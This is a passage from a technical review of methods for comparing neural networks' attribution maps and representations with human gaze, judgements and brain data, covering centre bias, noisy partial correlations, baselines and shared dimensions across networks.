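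For all three kinds of map, people did better with a picture's own mask than with another picture's. The advantage was largest for the AlexNet maps that had best matched the human ones, and smaller for two methods from the Grad-CAM family applied to the same network. Another picture's mask is a sensible control because it also tends to be bright in the middle, so a shared preference for the centre can't explain the result.

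For the opposite test, the researchers used the human maps to mask pictures and gave the masked pictures to the networks. They took each network's top category for the full picture, found its rank $r$ among the $N$ categories for the masked picture, and calculated a score of $N/(r+N)$. With 1,000 categories, a label that stays in first place scores 0.999, one that falls to 100th scores 0.91, and one that falls to last scores 0.5. The networks scored higher with the right mask for every kind of human map. The difference was large for maps of how recognisable people found each patch, and smaller for eye-tracking maps.

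These results show that regions useful to one side carry information for the other, but not that both choose the same regions, since any mask that uncovers most of the object should beat a mask made for another picture. The score is also lenient, because a network that ranks the right category 100th instead of first has failed to recognise the picture but loses less than a tenth of the score.

In a harder follow-up to the drawing experiment, Müller and colleagues asked people whether a 5% fragment of a picture matched a label. The wrong labels came from a similar category, such as "windmill" for a lighthouse. The fragments came from people's gaze, from people's drawings, or from Grad-CAM or XRAI maps of a ResNet-152 trained to name 365 kinds of scene. The ResNet-152 then classified the same fragments with the rest of the picture blacked out. The table gives people's error rate on the fragments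 and the share of fragments for which the network's five best guesses included the right category.

| Who chose the 5% | Lighthouses, windmills: people's errors | Network right | Deserts, wheat fields: people's errors | Network right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's gaze | 4.0% | 35% | 12.9% | 5% |
| People's drawings | 4.2% | 80% | 10.4% | 15% |
| Network, by Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 30% | 15.0% | 15% |
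| Network, by XRAI | 7.5% | 50% | 19.4% | 0% |

On pictures of lighthouses and windmills, people and the network both did better with XRAI's fragments than with Grad-CAM's, which often showed the foot of the building and hid the top. On landscapes, both did better with Grad-CAM's. People did equally well with fragments that people had chosen by gaze and by drawing, but the network recognised 80% of the drawn fragments of lighthouses and windmills and only 35% of the ones from gaze.

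The network also did better on the drawn fragments than on the ones its own maps picked out. A map is supposed to show what the network relies on, so this result is evidence against the maps, at least when researchers cut them down to 5%. Müller and colleagues suspect that the gaze fragments were hard for the network because they are scattered blobs with sharp edges, which people, unlike the network, can ignore. If so, the network's score depends on the shape of the visible area as well as its content.

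The study used only 20 pictures of each type and one network. The tasks also differed, since people judged one label and the network chose among 365. The network failed on every fragment of offices and dining rooms, while people made errors on 6% to 16% of them. With more than 30% of the picture visible, the network got about 90% of those rooms right from XRAI's regions, which had been the worst for people when 5% was visible. A ranking of maps at one fragment size may therefore not hold at another.

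### Eye movements and the grid problem

Comparing networks with people's eye movements raises a problem of resolution. In *Comparing Object Recognition in Humans and Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, van Dyck, Kwitt and colleagues (2021) recorded the eye movements of 45 people looking at 420 photographs in 12 everyday categories, such as dog, train and bed. They compared where each person looked during the first 150 milliseconds in the picture, roughly the time a single pass through the visual system takes, with the brightest point of Grad-CAM maps from three networks. A ResNet18 and vNet were trained from scratch on the same 12 categories, and a second ResNet18 had already been trained on ImageNet. The units in vNet respond to an increasingly large part of the picture from layer to layer, as in the human visual system.

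People could fixate anywhere on a picture, but a network's brightest point could fall only on the grid of positions in its last layer, which was 7 by 7 for ResNet18 and 4 by 4 for vNet. On a picture 224 pixels wide, each of vNet's cells is 56 pixels across, so a fixation at the corner of a cell is 40 pixels from its centre. People's fixations on a picture typically varied by less than 30 pixels. Measuring the distance in pixels would therefore penalise a network for having a coarse last layer. Van Dyck and his co-authors instead divided each picture into 16 blocks and counted how often people's average fixation and the network's brightest point fell in the same block.

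The blocks matched on 17.14% of pictures for vNet and 11.67% for the ResNet18 trained from scratch, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. The ResNet18 with ImageNet training agreed with people least, although it was right on 95.48% of pictures and people were right on 89.96%. This fits the trade-off between accuracy and alignment, but three networks are far too few to confirm it.

The chance level is too low for a fair test. Averaged over people, the first fixations almost all fell in the four middle blocks. A network whose brightest point fell at random in one of those four would match people about 25% of the time without having found the object. VNet's points were mostly central and ResNet18's lay more towards the edges, which could explain the whole difference between them.

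The blocks also suit vNet better than ResNet18. Each of vNet's 16 cells fills exactly one block, but ResNet18's middle row and column of cells, which make up 13 of its 49 positions, sit on the line between two blocks. The choice of block for a point near the centre of the picture can therefore be arbitrary. The researchers deserve credit for raising the problem, which they believe earlier comparisons had overlooked, but counting blocks only partly solves it.

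### Whether people can predict a network's features

These studies all ask whether people and networks pick the same regions, but a user who wants to understand a network may care more about whether its choices are predictable. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with 377 participants and six vision transformers. Two were trained on labels (one small, one medium), two on unlabelled pictures (DINOv2 and DINOv3) and two on pictures with captions (CLIP and SigLIP).

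The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break each network's representation into features. For each of 559 photographs, they selected the three features that mattered most to the network's answer. A participant saw a synthetic picture that strongly activated one feature, the nine photographs that activated it most, and maps of where it responded in each. The participant then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph.

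The score depends on how the clicked point ranks among all the points in that photograph's map. If $c$ is the share of points with a lower value than the clicked one, and $m$ is the share with a lower value than the map's average, then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{c}{m} & \text{if } c<m\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{c-m}{1-m} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a point of average strength scores 0.5. If the feature responds in one small spot, so that $m$ is 0.8, a click where the response is stronger than at 90% of the points scores 0.75.

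The medium transformer trained on labels scored highest, at 86 out of 100, and the small one scored 80.3. Four newer networks, all the same size as the medium transformer, scored lower: CLIP 79.7, DINOv3 79.6, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. Accuracy on ImageNet did not explain the ranking. Features that responded in small, well-defined areas were much easier to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.91 across the six networks. The scoring doesn't seem to have created this result, because luck helps less on small areas. Someone clicking at random would average about 0.35 on a feature with $m$ at 0.8 and 0.5 on one with $m$ at 0.5.

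Colin and colleagues also measured how far each network's important regions overlapped with the ones people choose. This overlap hardly predicted whether people could locate the features, with a rank correlation of 0.14. With only six networks, this doesn't rule out a relationship, since even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant. But there is no reason to expect a close link. In the invented example of the clipped dogs, both networks relied on fur, and their important regions had an overlap of only 0.2 with the ones people chose. Yet someone who had seen nine examples of a fur feature could easily point to the fur in a tenth picture. A network could also respond to a dog's head, as people do, through features that no one can make sense of.

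Some participants described features in words and rated their confidence. They were most confident about DINOv2, the network whose features people were worst at locating.

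## Ruling out what networks and people have in common anyway

A network and a person can both mark the dog in a photograph simply because the dog is large, sharp and in the middle. Almost any method of marking part of a picture would find it, even one that always marks the centre. To learn whether the network and the person recognise dogs in a similar way, researchers first have to work out how much agreement these features alone would produce.

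### Causes of agreement without a shared strategy

| Shared cause | How it produces agreement | Agreement it raises |
|---|---|---|
| One large object | Any two maps that mark the object overlap, whichever part of it each observer needs | All three kinds, for maps |
| Framing | Photographers put the subject in the middle, and people tend to look at the middle whatever is there | All three, for maps |
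| Contrast | Edges and bright patches attract the eye and produce strong responses in a network's first layers | All three, for maps |
| Human-written labels | Labels and captions steer networks towards the objects that people thought important | Model–model and model–human |
| Common training pictures | Networks learn the same shortcuts and fail together when the shortcuts stop working | Model–model |
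| Image quality | Blurred or badly lit pictures are hard for everyone | All three, for errors |

Some of this agreement is genuine, because marking the object is a sensible strategy and a network that ignored the object would be worrying. But the pictures and the training produce this agreement whether a network relies on the dog's head or its fur, so the agreement can't show which one the network uses.

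Some causes of agreement are easier to remove than others. Averaging human maps over many photographs gives a good estimate of the effect of framing. Networks trained on unlabelled pictures avoid human labels, but people still chose to take most of those pictures.

### How far two agreement figures fix the third

Suppose that two networks' maps correlate at 0.9 and that the first network's maps correlate at 0.5 with people's. The second network's maps could then correlate with people's at anywhere from 0.07 to 0.83.

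To see why, call the two networks' maps $A$ and $B$ and the average human map $H$, and rescale each to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If $A$ and $B$ correlate at $a$, and $A$ and $H$ at $b$, then

$$B=aA+\sqrt{1-a^2}\,U,\qquad H=bA+\sqrt{1-b^2}\,V$$

where $U$ and $V$ are the leftover parts of $B$ and $H$, which don't correlate with $A$. Multiplying the two expressions and averaging over the picture gives

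$$r_{BH}=ab+\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}\;r_{UV}$$

The correlation between the leftovers, $r_{UV}$, can be anything from −1 to 1. With $a=0.9$ and $b=0.5$, the first term is 0.45 and the square root is 0.38, which gives the range above. A correlation of 0.9 still leaves 19% of the variation in $B$ unexplained by $A$, and that part may or may not match people.

*when is correlation transitive*, a post on LessWrong, gives this proof and also shows that, if nothing else is known about the three measurements, the best guess for the third correlation is the product $ab$. It also shows that two networks that match people equally well are certain to correlate positively with each other only if each correlates with people at more than about 0.71. Real networks are far below that. The best standard network that Fel and colleagues tested had a raw correlation of about 0.25 with the ClickMe maps, and two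 networks at that level could correlate with each other at anything from −0.88 to 1.

The same limits apply to rank correlations and to linear CKA, which is also a cosine, and they still hold after averaging over photographs. They don't apply to overlap scores such as IoU.

### Removing what a third measurement shares

The leftover correlation is useful in its own right. To find what two networks share beyond the human map, take $H$ as the common reference and solve for the correlation between the leftovers of $A$ and $B$:

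$$r_{AB\cdot H}=\frac{r_{AB}-r_{AH}\,r_{BH}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{AH}^2)(1-r_{BH}^2)}}$$

The partial correlation measures how much two networks agree after removing what each shares with the human map. If the networks correlate at 0.8 with each other and each correlates at 0.5 with the human map, their partial correlation is $(0.8-0.25)/0.75$, or 0.73. This is only slightly below 0.8, so most of the networks' agreement has little to do with what they share with people. The partial correlation doesn't identify the cause, which could be common training data, a similar architecture or a coarse attribution method.

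$H$ can be anything researchers can measure. If $H$ is a map of the centre, for example, the formula shows how much of the agreement between a network and a person remains after accounting for any shared preference for the middle of the picture.

### When the thing removed is noisy

Partial correlation gives the wrong answer when the third measurement contains error, as human data always do. Suppose two networks each have a true correlation of 0.7 with people and share nothing else. They will correlate with each other at $0.7\times0.7=0.49$. With perfect human data, the numerator of the formula is $0.49-0.49$, and the partial correlation is correctly 0.

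Now suppose the human data have a reliability of 0.5. Each network's measured correlation with people falls to $0.7\times\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.495. The correlation between the networks stays at 0.49, because it doesn't involve any human data. The partial correlation becomes

$$\frac{0.49-0.245}{1-0.245}=0.32$$

If people answer carelessly or inconsistently, the human map is noisy, and removing it removes only part of what people and networks have in common. The 0.32 could come entirely from this noise, and a researcher would then wrongly conclude that the networks share something people lack.

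*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and over 120 days they correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. Across 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, the false link was statistically significant in 92%.

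A larger sample makes the error worse, because the noisy measurements do contain the false link, and more data make it easier to detect. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate a false-positive rate of 25%, instead of the intended 5%, for 30,000 observations with correlations of only 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.8. A map of 224 by 224 pixels has about 50,000 values. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the effective sample is smaller, but a significant partial correlation between maps is still very weak evidence of a real link.

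The remedy is to include the reliability in the calculation. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which estimate the true quantities behind noisy measurements. In the simple case above, dividing 0.495 by $\sqrt{0.5}$ restores the 0.7, and the partial correlation returns to 0. But the result is sensitive to the assumed reliability. A value of 0.6 would give a partial correlation of 0.14, and a value of 0.4 would give −0.32.

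The size of the false residual depends on how reliable the human maps are and how closely the networks match people. In this example, it would be 0.16 with the reliability of the ClickMe maps, about 0.80. If the true correlations with people were 0.3 instead of 0.7, it would be about 0.05 even at a reliability of 0.5. Noise in a human map is therefore a serious problem mainly when the networks match that map well.

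### Authentic pictures or good pictures

In Re Depaolini and Hasson's study of how authentic AI-generated pictures look, the 25 participants also rated each picture's quality, and the two average ratings correlated at 0.84. A network could therefore appear to predict authenticity by detecting blur and distortion. To check for this, Re Depaolini and Hasson removed the effect of the quality ratings from both the human authenticity ratings and the networks' predictions of them.

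| Network | Correlation with authenticity ratings | Correlation with quality ratings | Correlation with authenticity after removing quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow Twins | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| EfficientNetB3 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.20 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.16 |
| ResNet152 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| VGG-19 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
| VGG-16 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.01 |

The VGG networks predicted authenticity somewhat better than EfficientNetB3 did, but almost all of their success came from quality. Their predictions correlated more strongly with quality than with the authenticity ratings they had learned to predict. An attribution map from a VGG network would therefore mostly highlight signs of a good or bad picture, and would mislead a researcher who read it as a map of what makes a picture look real.

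Noise in the ratings also affects this result, because their reliability is only 0.76 for quality and 0.67 for authenticity. Suppose quality and authenticity were one property that people rated twice with some error. A network that detected only that property, and correlated with the quality ratings as strongly as Barlow Twins did, would still have a partial correlation of about 0.14. If a separate group had rated quality, the partial correlation would be about 0.24, the same as for Barlow Twins.

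The lower figure arises because the same 25 people gave both ratings. Given their reliabilities, the two sets of ratings should correlate at no more than 0.71 if their errors are independent, so the observed 0.84 suggests that the errors overlap. For example, someone who disliked a picture may have rated it lower for both quality and authenticity. Removing the quality ratings therefore also removes some of the error in the authenticity ratings.

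The best evidence that the 0.24 isn't just noise comes from the VGG networks. They matched the quality ratings as closely as Barlow Twins did, yet almost nothing remained after the researchers removed the same noisy ratings from the networks' predictions. Noise in the ratings should have left a similar residual in all three networks. The size of the 0.24 is still uncertain, because with 137 test pictures a partial correlation that size has a margin of error of about 0.16 either way. Re Depaolini and Hasson found it highly significant, but their test treated ten retrained copies of the network as ten independent observations.

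### The pull of the centre

People look towards the middle of a picture more than its content alone would explain. *Debiasing Central Fixation Confounds Reveals a Peripheral "Sweet Spot" for Human-like Scanpaths* (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026) lists proposed reasons, including where photographers place their subjects, how experimenters present the pictures, the mechanics of eye movement, and what viewers have learned about where to find useful information.

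They tested how much this affects scores, using the eye movements of people recognising 9,116 tiny pictures. They compared the human gaze sequences with a policy that looks at the centre for all 12 steps and with one that looks at a corner. The centre policy's distance from the human sequences was 702 and the corner policy's was 2,024, where lower is better. They also trained a network that sees a picture only through a series of small glimpses and chooses where to look next. The best of its 36 versions scored 784, which was worse than the centre policy.

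The team then proposed a corrected score. It rescales four measures so that the corner scores 0 and a perfect copy of the person's own sequence scores 1, subtracts the centre's score and averages the results. It also adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for human-like movement. The highest corrected score was 0.029, and the most accurate version scored 0.006. Even the 0.029 seems to come from the movement bonus, because that version did worse than the centre on at least two of the four measures. The team also applied the score to seven versions of earlier glimpse-based networks (Pan, Yonekura and Kuniyoshi, 2026, *EVA*), and four of them scored zero or below.

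These networks never saw human gaze in training. Networks trained on recordings of human attention could be expected to also learn people's habits. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) tested six programs that predict where people will look. Four were deep networks trained on human attention, and two were older detectors that respond to contrast and other image statistics. The study compared them with a plain bright spot in the middle of the frame, using webcam recordings of 2,993 US adults who viewed 83 news photographs. The score is the chance that a map ranks a place someone looked at above a comparison place, so guessing would score 0.5.

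| Map | Comparison places from anywhere in the picture | Comparison places from gaze on other pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Bright spot in the centre | 0.715 | 0.502 |
| Four deep networks | 0.681–0.692 | 0.534–0.543 |
| Two older detectors | 0.549–0.563 | 0.513–0.522 |
| Gaze of other people viewing the same picture | 0.735 | 0.547 |

On the ordinary score, the bright spot did better than all six programs. Webcams locate gaze imprecisely, but the spot also did better among the tenth of viewers whom the webcams tracked best. The second score uses the places where people looked in other photographs for comparison, which cancels the general preference for the middle. On that score, the spot did no better than guessing, and all the networks beat it.

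Sirotkina also examined what the programs' maps depend on, and found that closeness to the centre had by far the largest effect in the deep networks, with standardised coefficients of 0.43 to 0.55, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 for local contrast. In the older detectors, local contrast had the larger effect. The deep networks' maps were still more than a blurred spot at the centre, since closeness to the centre, contrast, the presence of people and object size together explained only 21% to 38% of the variation in them. The corrected scores also show that these networks had learned most of what other viewers' gaze could reveal about a particular picture.

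### Gaze and the attention of captioning networks

Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues carried out the fullest version of this check in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (2026). They trained four captioning networks, one for each pairing of an image processor (a convolutional network or a vision transformer) with a text generator (a transformer or an LSTM, an older design that carries a running memory from word to word). They recorded how strongly each network drew on each of 196 image patches while writing. These attention weights are part of the network's own calculation, whereas researchers compute attribution maps afterwards.

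The team compared the weights with the eye movements of 49 students, who viewed 200 photographs that each contained at least one person. One group described the scene, and the other described what someone in it was paying attention to. To account for people's tendency to look at the centre, the researchers calculated a "centre prior" for each photograph by averaging people's gaze over the other 199. They then calculated a partial correlation for each network and participant, controlling for the centre prior. The results below are for the group that described the scene.

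| Map | Correlation with a participant's gaze | After removing the centre prior |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network + LSTM | 0.222 | 0.109 |
| Vision transformer + LSTM | 0.206 | 0.128 |
| Convolutional network + transformer | 0.152 | 0.098 |
| Vision transformer + transformer | 0.118 | 0.072 |
| Molmo 7B-D, a much larger pretrained network | 0.234 | 0.180 |
| GBVS, an older program that finds places unlike the rest of the picture | 0.229 | 0.042 |
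| Edge strength | 0.198 | 0.134 |
| Outline of the people in the picture | 0.200 | 0.147 |
| Centre prior | 0.233 | −0.005 |
| Another participant | 0.248 | 0.203 |

The centre prior correlated better with people's gaze than any of the four trained networks did. Controlling for it with partial correlation halved the best network's score of 0.222. That network's maps correlated at 0.55 with the centre prior, which correlated at 0.233 with people's gaze. Following the centre would by itself give the network a correlation of about $0.55\times0.233=0.13$ with people, more than half of its score.

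The study's main finding was that networks with an LSTM as the text writer matched people's gaze much better than networks with a transformer. In the two convolutional networks, removing the centre reduced this advantage from 0.070 to 0.011, which was no longer statistically significant. The LSTM networks' maps were almost uniform, with attention spread over about 195 of the 196 patches, while people concentrated on the equivalent of about 26. Rank correlation doesn't measure how much patches differ, so a faint lean towards the middle was enough for a good score. But the LSTM networks kept a clear lead in the other three comparisons, across the two tasks.

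Christian and colleagues also correlated every map with every other map. Of the three older saliency programs, GBVS was the closest to all four trained networks. But GBVS's maps correlated at 0.93 with the centre prior, so the resemblance may show only that GBVS and the networks all favour the middle of the image, not that the networks had learned GBVS's criteria for what stands out.

The centre prior averages thousands of viewings, so it contains much less noise than a rating by 25 people, and removing it leaves a more trustworthy residual. But this can still remove too much, because people may look at the middle out of habit or because the person they want to describe is standing there, and the partial correlation treats both as centre bias. Agreement between participants also fell, from 0.248 to 0.203, and some of that loss was probably real agreement about the subject. Photographs with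 the subject off to one side would separate the two explanations better than a statistical correction can.

### Four baselines to report

A comparison of maps is much easier to interpret when it includes the scores of simple alternatives on the same pictures, with the same human data and the same measure.

The simplest baseline is a map that is bright in the centre and the same for every picture. Researchers can draw a blurred spot, as Sirotkina did, or average the human maps of all the other pictures, as Christian and colleagues did. The average is a stricter test because it captures patterns specific to the study's people and photographs. In the ClickMe comparison, the average human map matched people better than half of the 84 networks did. If a network doesn't beat this baseline, its agreement with people isn't evidence that it responds to the same things in the picture.

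Comparing gaze with the object's outline tests whether networks and people agree on more than where the object is. When participants described what someone was paying attention to, the outline of the people in the photograph correlated with the participants' gaze at 0.266, almost as well as another participant's gaze did (0.272). No network in the study correlated with gaze as well as the outline did, with or without the centre prior. The correlation inside the outline is still needed to show whether networks and people use the same parts of the object.

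To measure how much agreement comes from the general form of human maps, a researcher can score a network's map of one picture against a human map of another, such as a beagle against a teapot, and average the scores over many such pairs. Unlike an averaged spot, each mismatched map keeps the size and sharpness of a real one. In ClickMe, two players' maps of different pictures correlated at 0.18. Correcting for this baseline also narrows the range of possible scores. After Sirotkina corrected for gaze on other pictures, other viewers of the same picture reached only 0.547, so a network's 0.54 was close to the best available.

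An untrained network of the same design is as useful a baseline for representations as for maps. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled networks by adding random noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. On 20 small pictures, the first layers of the scrambled networks had a CKA of 0.99, while the original network and a copy trained further on similar pictures scored only 0.95. Pictures with similar pixels stay similar after one layer of almost any network, and CKA counts this as agreement.

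Their remedy resembles partial correlation. They measured how similar the pictures' raw pixels were, subtracted the part of each network's similarity matrix that pixel similarity could predict, and then computed CKA. The score fell to 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. In a larger test, Cui and colleagues paired an ImageNet network with each of 50 networks trained on small pictures. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, all 50 pairs scored significantly above pairs of random networks on the corrected measure. On ordinary CKA, none did when the researchers made the random networks by adding noise, and 28% did when they shuffled the trained weights within each layer. A report should therefore state how the researcher made the random networks.

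From the fifth block on, neither score identified more than 4% of the pairs. This may be because the networks learned from different pictures and categories and so have little in common there, or because the correction doesn't work that deep in a network. Most comparisons with people use layers near the end, where removing the similarity of raw pixels is unlikely to be enough.

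## Testing whether what networks share is also what people share

Correcting an agreement score for framing or pixel similarity makes it fairer, but doesn't show whether what networks share with each other is also what they share with people. Researchers have tested this in two ways. One is to split each network's representation into a part that recurs in other networks and a part that doesn't, and check which part predicts people better. The other is to intervene, by training networks on human judgements or by synthesising images on which networks disagree.

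### Breaking representations into matching dimensions

Mahner and colleagues ran the largest test of the first kind, using 162 image networks and 22,248 photographs. The photographs came from THINGS, a collection of pictures of everyday objects, and showed 12 examples of each of 1,854 categories. The procedure had five steps.

1. Run every photograph through every network and record the layer just before the output.
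2. For each network, calculate how similar every two photographs $i$ and $j$ are from the distance between their representations $z_i$ and $z_j$:

$$S_{ij}=\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert z_i-z_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

   The similarity is 1 for identical representations and approaches 0 for distant ones. The constant $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls.

3. Give each photograph 50 scores, none of them negative, so that multiplying two photographs' scores together and adding up comes as close as possible to their similarity: $S_{ij}\approx\sum_k W_{ik}W_{jk}$. This is non-negative factorisation, and each of the 50 columns of scores is a dimension.
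4. For every pair of networks, match the 50 dimensions of one with the 50 of the other, using each dimension once, so that the total agreement is as high as possible.
5. Average each dimension's agreement with its 161 counterparts. This is its universality.

Step 3 makes the dimensions easier to interpret. Because no score is negative, two photographs can be similar only if both score highly on the same dimension, such as one for animals or round objects. Step 4 is necessary because the factorisation produces the dimensions in no particular order, so one network's third dimension may correspond to another's fortieth.

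The measure of agreement is the squared cosine between two columns of scores. In an invented example, one network's dimension gives three dogs scores of 3, 2 and 2 and three teapots scores of 0, 0 and 1, while another network's dimension gives the same images 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 and 0. The squared cosine is $16^2/(18\times18)$, or 0.79, so the two dimensions seem to capture the same thing. But a dimension that responds mainly to teapots, scoring the dogs 1, 1 and 1 and the teapots 2, 3 and 2, still gets about 0.23 against the first one. Columns without negative numbers usually overlap to some extent, so the researchers corrected each score by shuffling the images, as Gröger and colleagues did for CKA.

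After the correction, universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54 across the 8,100 dimensions. To estimate the highest score they could expect, the researchers factorised each network repeatedly from different random starts. The resulting dimensions agreed with one another at a median of 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of this level. The true limit is probably lower, because the repeated factorisations used the same trained network each time, and networks retrained from scratch can differ considerably in their last layers.

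### Which dimensions predict people

Mahner and colleagues tested the dimensions against 4.6 million answers people gave in the odd-one-out task. They split each network's dimensions into the 25 most universal and the 25 least universal, and predicted people's choices from each half alone. Averaged over the networks, the more universal half predicted 42% of choices and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

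Both figures are low compared with the noise ceiling of about 67%. The universal half gets about a quarter of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and the other half about a tenth. Using all 50 dimensions raised the average only to 43.8%, so the universal half contains most of the information in these representations that helps the prediction.

Networks whose dimensions were more universal on average also predicted people better, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 162 networks. The correlation was 0.74 for predicting the activity of neurons in two monkeys' inferotemporal cortex.

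To find out what the dimensions represent, the researchers chose 1,059 of them and showed people the 64 photographs that scored highest on each, with at most one per category. Participants decided whether the photographs shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. The majority answer was "neither" for 78% of the least universal dimensions and 4% of the most universal. Concepts, alone or with a visual property, accounted for 80% of the most universal dimensions.

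These labels depend on human opinion, but a check that used no raters gave a similar result. Descriptions of the object categories, taken from a language model and a dictionary-like database, predicted scores on universal dimensions much better than scores on other dimensions. Simple image statistics such as colour and contrast predicted scores on universal dimensions no better than scores on the others.

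Removing a less universal dimension damaged the reconstruction of a network's similarities about as much as removing one that other networks shared. So a network's arrangement of photographs depends heavily on dimensions that people mostly can't interpret and that predict little of what people do.

### Categories and untrained networks

The link between universality and people's judgments could merely reflect shared categories. Many of the networks learned from category labels, and people judging three objects also think about categories. A dimension that separates food from tools would then recur across networks and predict people's judgments because the networks and people had learned the same human classification.

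To test this, Mahner and colleagues measured, for each network, how similar a dimension's scores were for photographs of the same category. Removing the effect of this measure lowered the correlation between universality and human choices from 0.76 to 0.58, but barely changed the correlation with monkeys' neurons. Categories therefore explain some of the link between universality and human choices, and may explain more than this adjustment removes, because it uses only one average per network. A test within single categories failed because 12 photographs per category were too few to measure universality reliably.

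A more serious difficulty is that untrained networks show a similar link. The researchers also analysed 79 architectures with random weights. These networks had a universality of 0.22, close to the average of 0.20 among trained networks, and their universality correlated at 0.67 with how well they predicted human choices. The correlation of 0.76 among trained networks is therefore weak evidence that learning created the link. Some of the correlation could come from the statistics of photographs and from how network architectures process them.

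Other results are stronger evidence for learning. Untrained networks had a universality of only 0.047 when scored against the trained ones, barely above the 0.030 for random noise, so the dimensions untrained networks share with each other differ from those trained networks share. Untrained networks also predicted only 35.2% of human choices, close to guessing. Their universality had almost no correlation (0.06) with how well they predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons.

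### Looking for the cause of convergence

Mahner and colleagues next compared groups of networks that differed mainly in one respect.

| What varied | Networks compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 networks trained to classify ImageNet | No significant difference |
| Training task | 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same indoor pictures | Clear difference, with recognising objects and scenes highest |
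| Method of learning from unlabelled pictures | 10 ResNet-50s | Methods that learn by comparing pictures scored higher, but not significantly |
| Pictures alone, captions or both | 9 transformers trained on the same 15 million pictures | Captions alone scored lowest, but not significantly |
| ImageNet's 1,000-category or 21,000-category version | 12 networks, matched by architecture family | No significant difference |
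| Collection of captioned pictures | 7 image-text transformers | Less variation than in random groups of seven |

ImageNet accuracy and the number of weights also had almost no relation to universality. The researchers conclude that no single design choice explains universality, and suggest that it is a general property of successful visual learning.

The evidence on architecture is good because the comparison was large, but the evidence on the training objective is weaker. Among the 23 ResNet-50s, the training task accounted for an estimated 60% of the variation in universality, and average scores for the task groups ranged from 0.05 to 0.12. The two other comparisons of objectives were too small to settle much. The difference between methods of learning from unlabelled pictures was large, and it was significant before correction for multiple tests but not after. The comparison of nine transformers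 was too small to rule out a sizeable effect of captions.

The objective also mattered in the earlier odd-one-out study by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues. If universality tracks agreement with people as closely as the correlation of 0.76 suggests, the objective should affect universality too.

The seven image-text networks are also less informative than they appear. They shared an architecture and an objective, so they would probably have varied less than seven networks chosen at random even if the training pictures mattered a lot. Four other networks that differed only in their training pictures ranged from 0.056 for one trained only on faces to 0.106 for one trained on ImageNet, but their training sets differed in size as well as subject.

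Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that developers built most of these networks for tasks people find useful, and that the photographs show everyday objects. When they repeated the analysis with photographs of cluttered scenes, the networks ranked in largely the same order (a correlation of 0.81), but those photographs also showed household objects. "Universal" here means common among networks built for human purposes and tested on things people have names for. Networks trained and tested on satellite images might share quite different dimensions.

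### Shared dimensions in the human brain

Chen and Bonner made the same kind of split with a different method and compared the networks with people's brains instead of their choices. They broke each layer's representation into principal components, the independent directions along which the photographs vary most. They measured a component's universality by how accurately, on average, a linear formula could predict it from each of the other networks. They measured its brain similarity by how accurately a formula could predict it from scans of eight people who had looked at the same 872 photographs.

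Most of the more than 200,000 components scored near zero on both measures, and hardly any of those found in only a few networks matched the brain. The researchers could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its overall similarity to the brain.

A component that depends on small details of the photographs is hard to predict from anything, which may explain why so many components scored near zero on both measures. That doesn't explain why brain similarity rose sharply among the most universal components of trained networks but only gradually in untrained ones.

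Fitting linear formulas makes this test more lenient than matching dimensions one to one. The two studies used different photographs, networks and human data, which makes their agreement more convincing. However, Chen and Bonner's result doesn't show that people use these dimensions to make decisions, because a brain scan can contain information that has no effect on behaviour.

### Local dimension, accuracy and agreement

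In *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI* (2026), Yu, Ma and colleagues looked for a geometric property that might explain why some networks agree more with each other and with the brain. Local intrinsic dimension measures how many directions are available to move in around a typical image in the representation. If $T_j$ is the distance from an image to its $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate from $K$ neighbours is

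$$\hat m=\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

An image whose three nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2 and 4 has a local dimension of about 1. For distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 4.7. In a space with many directions, most neighbours are at nearly the same distance, because there is far more space slightly further out.

Yu and colleagues averaged the estimate of local dimension over all the images. Networks with a lower local dimension agreed more with each other, predicted brain scans better and were more accurate on ImageNet. Networks that were larger or trained on more data tended to have a lower local dimension. This would fit the idea that training gradually removes the variation around each image that is specific to one network and leaves the variation that other networks and people also have.

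The evidence is correlational, though, and bigger networks with more training data improve on all of these measures together, so local dimension might cause the agreement or just accompany it. When the researchers extended the analysis to 51 networks from four architecture families, they also used the neighbourhood sizes that had worked best in earlier comparisons. These were 50 neighbours for agreement between networks and 1,000, which is not very local, for agreement with the brain.

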